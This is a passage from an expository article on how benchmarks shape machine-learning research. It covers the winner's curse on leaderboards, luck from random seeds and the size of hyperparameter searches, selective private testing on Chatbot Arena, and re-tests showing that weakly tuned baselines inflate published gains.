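A well-known benchmark may make a paper easier to publish, which would explain the concentration, but there are other explanations. Researchers need common data to compare methods, and few institutions can afford to collect medical records or self-driving car logs. Koch and colleagues regard some concentration as healthy for these reasons. Their figures also cover only which benchmarks researchers choose, not what happens to the methods that score highest.

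### The case against SOTA-chasing

Critics use the term "SOTA-chasing" for papers that report record numbers and contribute little else. Some computational linguists blame it partly on overloaded conferences, where software assigns papers to reviewers who may know little about the topic but can still understand a record score. These critics complain that such papers crowd out linguists and others whose work doesn't involve a popular dataset, and that claims of superhuman scores raise expectations that products then fail to meet. Their account rests on long experience of the field, not on systematic data. They also point out that shared tests don't have to be competitions. Participants in the Text Retrieval Conference, a long-running series of tests of search methods, have to sign a form agreeing not to advertise their results.

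Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, worry more about work that no existing benchmark can assess. They borrow the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one function and later becomes decisive for another. For instance, bones that once worked the jaw became part of the mammalian middle ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. This is hard when a new approach must immediately compete with established methods that have had years of tuning and software development. Lotfi and colleagues call the resulting loss of ideas an "exaptation tax".

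They expect this tax to be heaviest in research on whether AI systems are safe, interpretable and aligned with human values. People disagree about what safety or interpretability requires, while the question of whether a photograph contains a bird has a right answer. A popular benchmark could therefore settle the definition of either term before anyone knows whether that definition is good.

In 2024, the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson published a longer history of how the field narrowed. As Lotfi and colleagues summarize that history, benchmarks let researchers put aside old disputes about the nature of intelligence and measure what systems could do. After 2012, adding data and computing power to deep networks reliably raised scores, and researchers converged on that approach. Lotfi and colleagues cite evidence that the themes of AI research have become narrower, but concede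 that the cost of computing and agreement on methods that work also contributed.

Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, argues that benchmarking also ties research to the present. Each new record improves on the last one rather than moving towards a defined goal. When scores approach the maximum, researchers design a harder benchmark and the sequence starts again, so they come to expect more small gains on similar tasks. Campolo doesn't test this hypothesis. A new benchmark can also disrupt the sequence, as ImageNet did by giving vision researchers enough labelled photographs to train much larger networks.

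Lotfi and colleagues propose remedies that would keep benchmarks in use. Conferences could rank submissions separately for novelty and for performance, and accept the best papers from both lists. They could also draw lots among papers of similar quality, which would avoid the bias that arises when reviewers all rely on benchmark results as a shortcut and make the same mistakes. Exploratory work would get its own venues and long-term funding, and researchers could cite a good review as a scholarly contribution. The lottery might change less than expected, since the NeurIPS experiments suggest that decisions on borderline papers are already partly random.

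Nobody can observe the ideas that died out, which is a difficulty for this whole argument. Its examples all concern ideas that eventually succeeded. Lotfi and colleagues reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which ones will prove essential. That is a reason to preserve some variety, but a conference can't use it to decide how many places to take from work that is already showing results.

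### The case for shared tests

Defenders of benchmarks can point to what research was like without them. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, dismissed speech recognition as the work of "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers", and discouraged further funding. Campolo, though critical of benchmarking, says it helped the field recover from this distrust. Rival camps could settle a dispute by running their systems on the same data, without first agreeing on a theory. Koch and colleagues add that once a wealthy institution has paid for a dataset, everyone else can use it, which lowers the cost of taking part.

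The statistician David Donoho goes further. In a 2017 article that Campolo quotes, he wrote that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically. In 2024 he called the combination of shared data, shared code and open competition "frictionless reproducibility". It lets anyone who reads about a new method run it, change one part and see whether the score improves. Others then build on real improvements and should soon discover false ones. But success and benchmarks could also go together because tasks with clear right answers are easier both to score and to solve.

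Benjamin Recht, in a commentary on Donoho, compared machine learning to a huge genetic algorithm (a program that improves solutions by repeated variation and selection). He argued that researchers pursue goals they can approach in small, measurable steps and ignore the rest. His description is compatible with Donoho's, but people still disagree about how much of value lies among the ignored goals.

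Shared tests can also help outsiders, because the scoring doesn't depend on where an entrant works. The decisions that Tran and colleagues studied, by contrast, favoured some institutions. But an outsider may still lack the computing power to compete. Among the highly cited papers that Birhane and colleagues read, the share with an author from a large technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19.

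The defenders' best-known success is AlexNet, the deep network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Neural networks had fallen out of favour around the turn of the century, when support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time. More data and better chips made AlexNet's result possible, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues trained the network on graphics processors. The contest made the result hard to dismiss, even for sceptics who didn't accept any theory of why deep networks work, because AlexNet had sorted the same test photographs as its rivals and made far fewer mistakes. The win sped up the adoption of deep learning in vision, speech and language.

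### Do methods that fail get dropped?

Defenders of benchmarks can also argue that adoption by other users is a second test. If a method works only for its inventors, other people will stop using it, however high its first score. AlexNet fits this view, because researchers later found deep networks useful for many other tasks. The winning Netflix Prize entry also fits, because Netflix never used it despite its top score.

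Some methods have spread without a top score. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network, claimed no superiority over existing methods. According to Lotfi and colleagues, one reviewer doubted it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. U-Net, a 2015 network design, was meant for outlining structures in biomedical images. Researchers later used it as the core of image generators because it suited that problem too.

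Abandonment is a less reliable sign of a method's worth. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997 and gathered citations slowly for a decade, but later powered voice assistants. Researchers had also proposed neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical systems stayed ahead until about 2014. These methods were probably as uncompetitive at the time as their benchmark scores suggested, and the scores rose once there was enough data and chips were fast enough. The field could adopt the methods then only because a few people had kept working on them while their scores were low.

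These cases come mostly from Lotfi and colleagues, who chose them to show the value of neglected ideas, and nearly all of them concern methods that became famous. The cases don't show how many record-breaking methods disappeared because nobody else could make them work, or how many poor ones are still in use.

Even if researchers always dropped methods that failed, the habits that produced those methods could persist. Authors get credit when a conference accepts their paper, and others may take years to find out that the method doesn't work for them. By then the authors may have permanent jobs and students. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless habits spread despite a heavy penalty for failed replications. In practice, researchers rarely face any penalty when their method goes out of use.

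## How much of a new record is luck or selective reporting?

Reviewers and users who favour the top score also favour lucky scores, because every score depends partly on which examples happened to be in the test. A lucky model is more likely to come first, so the top score tends to overstate the winner's true performance. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the company that most overestimates the oil in a field makes the highest bid. It affects even honest researchers who test each model once, and it gets worse when researchers can try many times and publish only the best attempt.

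### Twenty equally good models

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 75%, and someone tests them on the same 500 tasks. Each score has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/500), or 1.94 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the scores scatter around 75% in roughly a bell curve. The highest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the expected top score is

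75 + 1.87 × 1.94 ≈ 78.6%

Each of the 20 scores is unbiased on its own. The 3.6-point error arises because readers look at the highest score. It grows slowly with the number of models (100 equal models would give an expected top score of 79.9%) and, like the standard error, shrinks as the test gets longer.

Real models' errors are correlated, because models tend to fail on the same tasks and many entries on a leaderboard use the same underlying language model. Luck that all the models share, such as an easy set of tasks, doesn't help any of them overtake the others, so only the luck that differs between models contributes to the winner's curse. If every pair of scores has a correlation r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), which reduces it to 2.6 points at r = 0.5 and 1.6 points at r = 0.8. The excess also shrinks when the models differ in quality, because a model ten points better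 than its rivals doesn't need luck to win.

### The winner's curse on real leaderboards

The direct way to measure the excess would be to rebuild a benchmark many times with new tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, approximated this by resampling the tasks that already exist. One of their cases was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public software projects. Its leaderboard had 173 entries in February 2026, each of which combined a language model with software for editing and running code. The method has five steps:

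1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and keep every model's result on each task drawn.
2. Rank the models on these tasks, and subtract the winner's score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test with 268 tasks is noisier than one with 500.
5. Subtract the result from the published top score.

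The full set of tasks represents the truth, and each draw represents a benchmark. Keeping all the models' results on a task together preserves the correlation between them. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the published gaps between close rivals are partly luck. Using full-sized draws would mean taking those gaps as real, whereas the extra noise in smaller draws outweighs them and gives those rivals nearly equal chances of scoring higher.

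Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on a LiveBench test with 50 tasks. Seven exceeded one point. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders dropped by 0.9 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. In a separate robustness check, the correction was between 1.12 and 1.20 points, so the 0.9 figure is approximate.

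The same draws show how stable each model's rank is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues gave each model a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of its results, and grouped models into a tier if their ranges had a rank in common. The top tier contained 13 models, or 29 when the ranges covered 99%.

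The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these increases were smaller than 0.9 points. That threshold is only a rough guide to which increases could be luck, because the previous record was also a winner's score, and some of the inflation cancels out when one record is subtracted from the next. But an increase of more than 0.9 points may be luck too. If two entries each score about 79% and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. The median increase was only 0.8 points, or four tasks. Thirteen increases can still add up to clear progress over a year, even if hardly any of them is convincing alone.

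To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, ranked the models on the first half and rescored them on the second. The winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by an average of 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 points after. In simulations modelled on SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true accuracies, the correction reduced the average overstatement from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error for a single leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points. The correction therefore removes most of the average bias across many leaderboards, but researchers can't use it to work out how lucky a particular winner was.

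### Random seeds

Luck enters through training as well as through the draw of tasks. Training a neural network involves many random choices, such as the starting values of its parameters and the order of the training examples. One number, the random seed, determines all of these choices, and the researcher can change it at will.

Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same small network with 10,000 different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Longer training hardly reduced the spread. On ImageNet, Picard retrained three pretrained networks with 50 seeds each. The best and worst runs of each network differed by about half a point, which computer vision researchers widely treat as a significant improvement.

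Nobody tries 10,000 seeds for a paper, but with the standard deviation Picard found on CIFAR-10, the best of 20 would beat the average by about 0.4 points. Researchers can also search for a good seed without meaning to. Whenever they change a detail and retrain, they also get new random choices, and they keep the change if the score goes up. Reviewers then select from the more than 10,000 papers submitted to the main vision conferences each year. Picard thinks the published methods do work but many of the reported results are too high. The evidence is indirect, since the CIFAR-10 networks were only about as accurate as the best networks of 2016, and more accurate ones may vary less.

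Researchers disagree somewhat about whether choosing a seed is wrong. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examined 85 papers in computational linguistics and found that more than half used seeds in risky ways, for instance by fixing a single seed so that others could replicate the result. It recommends tuning the seed like any other setting. This is legitimate if researchers choose the seed using validation data (examples set aside for such decisions) and use the test set only afterwards. The test score is then a fair estimate of how that one trained model performs, but a poor estimate of how the method will perform when someone trains it again. Comparing the score with another method's is also unfair if the other method had only one seed.

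### Which kinds of variation matter most

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared how much different random choices affected results on five tasks in vision, language and biology. They varied one choice at a time, 200 times, while holding the others fixed. The split of examples into training and test data caused the most variance. The parameters' starting values usually caused less than half as much. The researchers also repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times, and this caused about as much variance as the starting values did.

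Researchers who want to be careful often train a model with several seeds and average the results, but this removes less of the noise than one might expect. If every run uses the same split of the data and the same hyperparameters, the runs share whatever luck those choices brought. For k runs that each have variance V and a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the average is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

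The first term vanishes as k grows, but the second approaches ρV. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand runs are no more informative than two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found much the same in practice. When they varied only the starting values, even 100 runs were at best as good as two runs with everything varied. Varying everything except the hyperparameters was far better, and took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 for the ideal procedure.

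Bouthillier and colleagues also estimated how often noise leads to wrong conclusions. The average improvement reported in a public catalogue of results was about twice the standard deviation of a single run. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of one run, so when two methods are equally good, the newer one will appear better by at least the average reported improvement about 8% of the time. In simulations, the usual practice of comparing single runs and accepting gains of this size produced false improvements in about 10% of cases. It also missed about 75% of the real improvements that they considered large enough to matter. Their own test, which checks whether the new method wins at least three quarters of paired runs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

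Language models also add randomness after training, because they usually pick each word partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs each of nine models on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest with 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and scores varied by up to 15 points between runs. Some developers now repeat such tests many times and report the average, as Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) does with 50 runs on AIME 2025. Repetition accurately measures how a model does on those 30 problems, but not how it would do on 30 others, for which the standard error may be as much as 9 points.

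### The best score and the size of the search

A researcher who tries 200 combinations of hyperparameters will usually find a better one than a researcher who tries five. The gain can hold on new data, but it comes from the search, not the method. Papers often report the best result but not the number of attempts it took.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best validation score for every size of search. Researchers can calculate it from trials they have already run, provided they chose the settings at random. If V is the score of a random trial, the expected best of n trials is

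Σ v·[P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the observed scores v. For example, if four trials scored 36%, 38%, 39% and 41%, the expected score is 38.5% for one trial and 39.5% for the best of two, and it approaches 41% as n grows.

The best method can depend on n, the number of trials. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical method) and a convolutional neural network on the task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and the neural network did better after that. They also revisited a published finding that ELMo, a system that turns words into numbers for other programs to use, works better left unchanged than trained further on each new task. They confirmed this for searches of between six hours and a day, but further training did better with ten days of computing.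 With less than two hours, an older and simpler system beat both.

The method Dodge and colleagues developed can also estimate how much computing went into a published result. They estimated that one result took about 18 days on a graphics processor, which the paper had not mentioned. They also found that another paper had tried too few settings for the older methods it used for comparison. Of 50 papers chosen at random from a 2018 language conference, none reported everything that Dodge and colleagues recommended.

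Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula is biased and tends to give values that are too low. In the example above, it allows the same trial to count twice, whereas averaging the better score over the six possible pairs of different trials gives 39.8%. But Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared three formulas and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, because a small bias can be worth accepting in exchange for less variance. The choice of formula changes the details of the curve, but the case for reporting it still holds.

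### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for language models that opened in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site calculates scores from these "battles" with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each model i a strength πᵢ and sets the probability that it beats model j at πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points is expected to win 64% of their battles, and a 50-point lead corresponds to 57%.

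Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied records of 2 million battles on the site, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Published records leave out models under private test, so the researchers also collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. This method can misidentify models, but the pattern was clear. Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had tested ten, and academic laboratories none. A company could see every variant's score, then publish only the score of the variant it chose to release. According to the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

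The paper acknowledges that Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They began the investigation after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they used a simulation to estimate the benefit of private testing. They first put the gain at about 100 points and, after revision, at about 50 points for the best of 20 variants. They also ran an experiment on the site, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

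LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It argues that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. LMArena's simulation, with 50 identical variants and 3,000 votes, gave an excess of about 11 points, which it says would fade as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation mixed up lucky variants with better ones, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help companies find their best model.

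The two sides' figures conflict less than their arguments do. After 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equal variants should score about 14 points too high, which is close to the operators' figure. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than chance variation in the votes would produce. In that case, the variants differ in how much voters like them, and less than 10 of the 50 points would be luck. The operators are probably right that luck explains little of the larger estimate. But even 11 points can move a model several places when models are close together. A company that picks from 27 variants also has an advantage over one that submits a single model, whether or not its gain is luck.

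The chosen variant may also suit Arena's voters better than it suits other users. In a statement quoted by Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, Arena's operators said after the Llama 4 release that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised for human preference. They separately added Meta's released version to the site. Willison criticised their first reply to Singh and colleagues, which said the site publishes scores only for models that companies release. That rule doesn't prevent a company from looking at all the scores before deciding what to release.

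Singh and colleagues also complained that access to data was unequal. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from battles, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. To measure the effect of such data, they trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested these against a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70%, while the score on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The operators objected that another language model judges ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human voters. Rankings on ArenaHard had closely matched those on the site, but this might not hold for models trained on Arena data.

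They also found that the site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ranking, because the mix of requests changes over time and retired models keep scores from an earlier mix. The operators replied that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could use it. They also said that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

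Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a company can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead decided in May 2025 that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. If earlier votes still count, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point excess to about 7. The site is now called Arena, and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, calls for a public list of retired models and a preliminary label on the score of any privately tested model until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

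### Entering the same model twice

A company can also benefit from luck without private tests, by publicly entering several near-identical models and advertising the one that ranks highest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that this helps the company under Arena's scoring system if its model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of coming first and there are enough models and votes. If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies instead, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. An extra copy also changes the competition for every other model, but Hays and colleagues showed that this effect becomes small as votes accumulate.

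They then ran simulations that treated Arena's scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality. Some models rose seven places or more with a single copy. The leading model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, so a little luck could move a model past many others. Copies helped most on the specialised leaderboards, such as the one for programming, where each pair of models had been compared 30 times or fewer.

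Their proposed correction requires each company to rank its own models in advance. No model can then score higher than any model its company ranked above it. Suppose a company enters two copies that would score 1,069 and 1,052, like Cohere's. Its best score is 1,069 if it ranked the luckier copy first; otherwise both copies get 1,052. Since the company can't know beforehand which copy will be lucky, its best score is on average the same as with a single entry. The site doesn't have to detect copies, which would be difficult because companies can disguise them with small changes.

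When companies rank their models correctly, the rule can't increase the largest error in the scores. But they may not know the right order, or may have reasons to misreport it. For example, a company might have a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one that could win the leaderboard for open models. If it truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unlucky score for that model also lowers the open model's score. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard, or only to models whose confidence intervals overlap.

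The rule also doesn't stop a company from testing 27 variants privately and then entering only the best. Hays and colleagues would allow private tests as long as the public score uses only votes cast after the release. That would remove the luck from the score, but the company could still choose the variant that Arena's voters liked best.

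## Do published gains survive a fair comparison?

A method can look better than it is because its score was lucky or because it was compared with a weak method. Authors usually report a gain over a baseline, an older or simpler method that they ran themselves or whose score they copied from an earlier paper. If the baseline's score is too low, the reported gain is too large. Testing on new examples won't reveal this, because a badly tuned baseline does badly on those too.

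Authors can favour their own method, often without meaning to. They may tune it for weeks and the baseline for an afternoon, or give it a larger network, more training data or more computing time. Small changes in protocol, such as cropping photographs differently, can also help it, as can the choice of datasets.

### A gain that equal tuning removes

Suppose an old method and a new one are equally good. With randomly chosen hyperparameters, each has an average accuracy of 70%, and accuracy varies between settings in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. The test set is so large that sampling error doesn't matter. A researcher tries 50 settings for the new method and five for the old one. The best of 50 draws lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, and the best of five lies 1.16 above it, so the expected results are

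new method: 70 + 2.25 × 2 = 74.5%

old method: 70 + 1.16 × 2 = 72.3%

The researcher reports a gain of 2.2 points. If both methods were tried with 50 settings, the expected gain would be zero. If the old method were one point better at every setting, it would still appear to lose by 1.2 points in the unequal comparison. The winner's curse does not contribute to the gain, because the best settings would do about as well on new data.

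### Re-tests from 2017 to 2021

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-tested three networks that predict the next word of a text: the LSTM, the newer Recurrent Highway Network, and NAS, a design found by automated search. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate and several other settings for each network, and ran until the results stopped improving. For one LSTM this took about 1,500 trials.

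The table gives their perplexity results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, for networks with 24 to 28 million parameters. A model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

| Network | Best earlier result | After tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
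| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three improved, but the LSTM went from last place to first. Melis and colleagues suspect that the highway network gained least because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reported a perplexity of 57.3 for an ordinary LSTM. But on Enwik8, a larger dataset that tests prediction letter by letter, the three networks performed almost equally well, and the best published highway network, which had been trained about ten times as long, stayed slightly ahead of them all.

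Language models had improved in these years and the scores were right, but some of the credit had gone to the wrong inventions. In 2014 an LSTM with 24 million parameters had a perplexity of 78.4. Melis and colleagues got 58.3 with the same basic network, and much of the improvement came from better training techniques. When they removed one of these, variational dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training), perplexity rose to 64.5.

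In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on seven versions of the generative adversarial network. They used the same network design throughout, tried 100 random settings for each version on each of four image datasets, and retrained the best setting 50 times. They scored the results by a measure of distance between generated and real images, so lower scores were better. No version was best on all four datasets, and the one that scored best on celebrity photographs, at 30.0, scored worst on MNIST. A poor version could also beat a good one if they tried many more settings for it.

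Lucic and colleagues concluded that extra computing and tuning may explain more of the published improvements than new algorithms do. But the versions they tested still performed differently. On the celebrity photographs, the better of the two versions from the original 2014 paper had a distance of 55.0, far worse than the best version's. The Wasserstein GAN, from 2017, had a lower average distance than that 2014 version on all four datasets, although the difference on MNIST was tiny.

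In metric learning, researchers train a network to place similar images close together, so that a program can, for example, find other photographs of the same kind of bird. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many authors had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. They compared 13 training objectives, plus a version of one that added a technique for selecting training examples, using the same network and image processing for all. They gave each 50 rounds of tuning on validation data and ten final training runs.

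On bird photographs, the contrastive loss found a correct nearest match 68.1% of the time, more often than any newer objective. The best newer objective for each dataset beat it on cars, by 85.5% to 81.8%, and on products from online shops, by 76.2% to 73.1%. Thirteen years of work had therefore improved accuracy by three or four points on two datasets and not at all on the third.

Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. It used only a small fraction of the available image pairs, and set one parameter of another old method, the triplet loss, to about ten times its best value. Most later authors cited these scores instead of running the old methods themselves. Other authors changed the network. A widely cited 2017 paper used ResNet50 while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on the birds, compared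 with 41.1% for GoogleNet.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) searched four conference series for neural networks that produce ranked lists of recommendations, such as films or products. They found 18 and could reproduce seven with reasonable effort. Six of the seven often lost to simple methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes had chosen, after each simple method was tuned with 35 trials. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) extended the search to 26 papers and reproduced 12. They tuned a wider range of older methods, with 50 trials each, and these beat 11 of the 12.

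One of the losing methods, SpectralCF, had won by a wide margin on the test data its inventors supplied, which contained far more ratings of popular films than a random split would. On new random splits, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular films to everyone. The best of the seven methods in the first study, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20%. It also beat a well-tuned linear model by up to 5% on some measures and matched it on another.

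The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design behind most current language models. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 proposed changes to it on models of about 223 million parameters. They kept the hyperparameters fixed for nearly all the variants and tuned only one, in 25 configurations. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference. The team also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct.

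Some changes did help. SwiGLU and GeGLU, which replace a simple function inside the network, improved results without slowing the network down, and a simpler way of rescaling its internal values made it better and faster. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each word, also improved results. But apart from small changes and ones that added parameters or slowed the model down, most of the successes came from people who had worked in the code library that Narang and colleagues used. The changes that didn't help may have depended on details of their inventors' code.

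### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have found the same problem in language model training. An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the usual choice is AdamW. Inventors of alternatives have claimed that their optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten of these alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

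They tuned each optimizer in three phases:

1. On small models, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, tried a range of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss (the model's average error in predicting text) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped.
2. On larger models, they tuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with the size of the model or the amount of data.
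3. For the largest models, they predicted the best values with a formula fitted to the earlier results. For AdamW they checked a prediction against a full search, and the two gave almost the same loss.

To measure each optimizer's speedup over AdamW, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results, L(D) = αD^(−B) + β, where D is the amount of training text and L is the loss. They used the curve to estimate how much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the other optimizer. If the other optimizer reaches a certain loss on 10 billion words and AdamW would need 14 billion, the speedup is 1.4.

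No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and on models with 1.2 billion parameters the best was only about 1.1 times as fast. At that size, the alternatives no longer improved scores on other benchmarks. AdamW averaged 67.2% over ten tests, and Muon, one of the strongest alternatives, averaged 67.0%. Changing only the learning rate in the well-known GPT-3 training recipe made AdamW nearly twice as fast. A badly chosen learning rate for the baseline could therefore account for even the largest published speedups.

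The smaller gains were real, however. Muon and several related optimizers consistently beat AdamW on models of up to about 500 million parameters, and their advantage grew with the amount of training text. Soap is one of these optimizers. Its inventors had tuned AdamW separately for their own comparison, and their published speedup was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Careful authors can still get a comparison wrong. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but the training code they used did not fully shuffle the text, and under those conditions AdamW worked best with an unusually low rate. With properly shuffled text and a higher rate for AdamW, Sophia had no significant advantage over it on models below 500 million parameters.

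Giving every method the same settings isn't fair either. For example, the optimizer Kron beats AdamW only if a setting called weight decay is about 0.5, but the conventional value is 0.1. Using the same settings usually favours the baseline, because people chose those settings for it.

In the latest re-test of the transformer, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each of 19 newer modifications, using the same text and without tuning for individual methods. They averaged accuracy over 12 language tests and estimated the noise from three runs of the unmodified model. Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, seven could not be distinguished from it, and six were clearly worse.

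Only two improvements remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and both were smaller than one percentage point. One, HybridNorm, then failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The other, Softpick, trained without trouble, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because three runs give a very uncertain estimate of noise. Directly comparing three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.005 (the chance of a difference this large if the two methods were equally good), which the same correction raises to about 0.10.

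The worst result came from replacing a standard step in the transformer with a sigmoid function, which cut average accuracy by 16 points but raised the loss by only 2.4%. Researchers who compared the models on loss alone would have judged them similar. Zhao and colleagues tested whether each of 19 modifications helps when added to an existing recipe, and most don't. Some might do better with settings chosen for them.

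### Failures that recur across subfields

Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 papers that had surveyed or criticised evaluation in some part of machine learning. They found weak baselines in many areas. Ordinary logistic regression matched neural networks at predicting outcomes from patients' records and did about as well as them on graphs. In one re-test of document search, a method from 2004 beat all the neural approaches developed by 2019. Critics had also found unequal tuning and mismatched networks in at least five areas.

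Liao and colleagues also describe gains that came from details of the code. PPO, an algorithm that learns by trial and reward, improved on an earlier one called TRPO, but its inventors had also added refinements such as a different way of setting the starting values. PPO without the refinements did worse than TRPO with them. PPO did better when both algorithms had the refinements or neither did, so the new algorithm helped, but less than the refinements. In image classification, a collection of such refinements raised an existing network's ImageNet accuracy by four points in 2018 and put it ahead of newer designs.

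Even the scoring can differ between papers. Machine translation researchers use a score called BLEU, which depends on settings that many authors don't report. Changing them can move the score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one dataset were only 0.14 points apart.

These examples show that the faults are widespread, but not what share of papers have them, because people seldom write critical surveys of areas where the comparisons are sound.

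### Choosing the tasks

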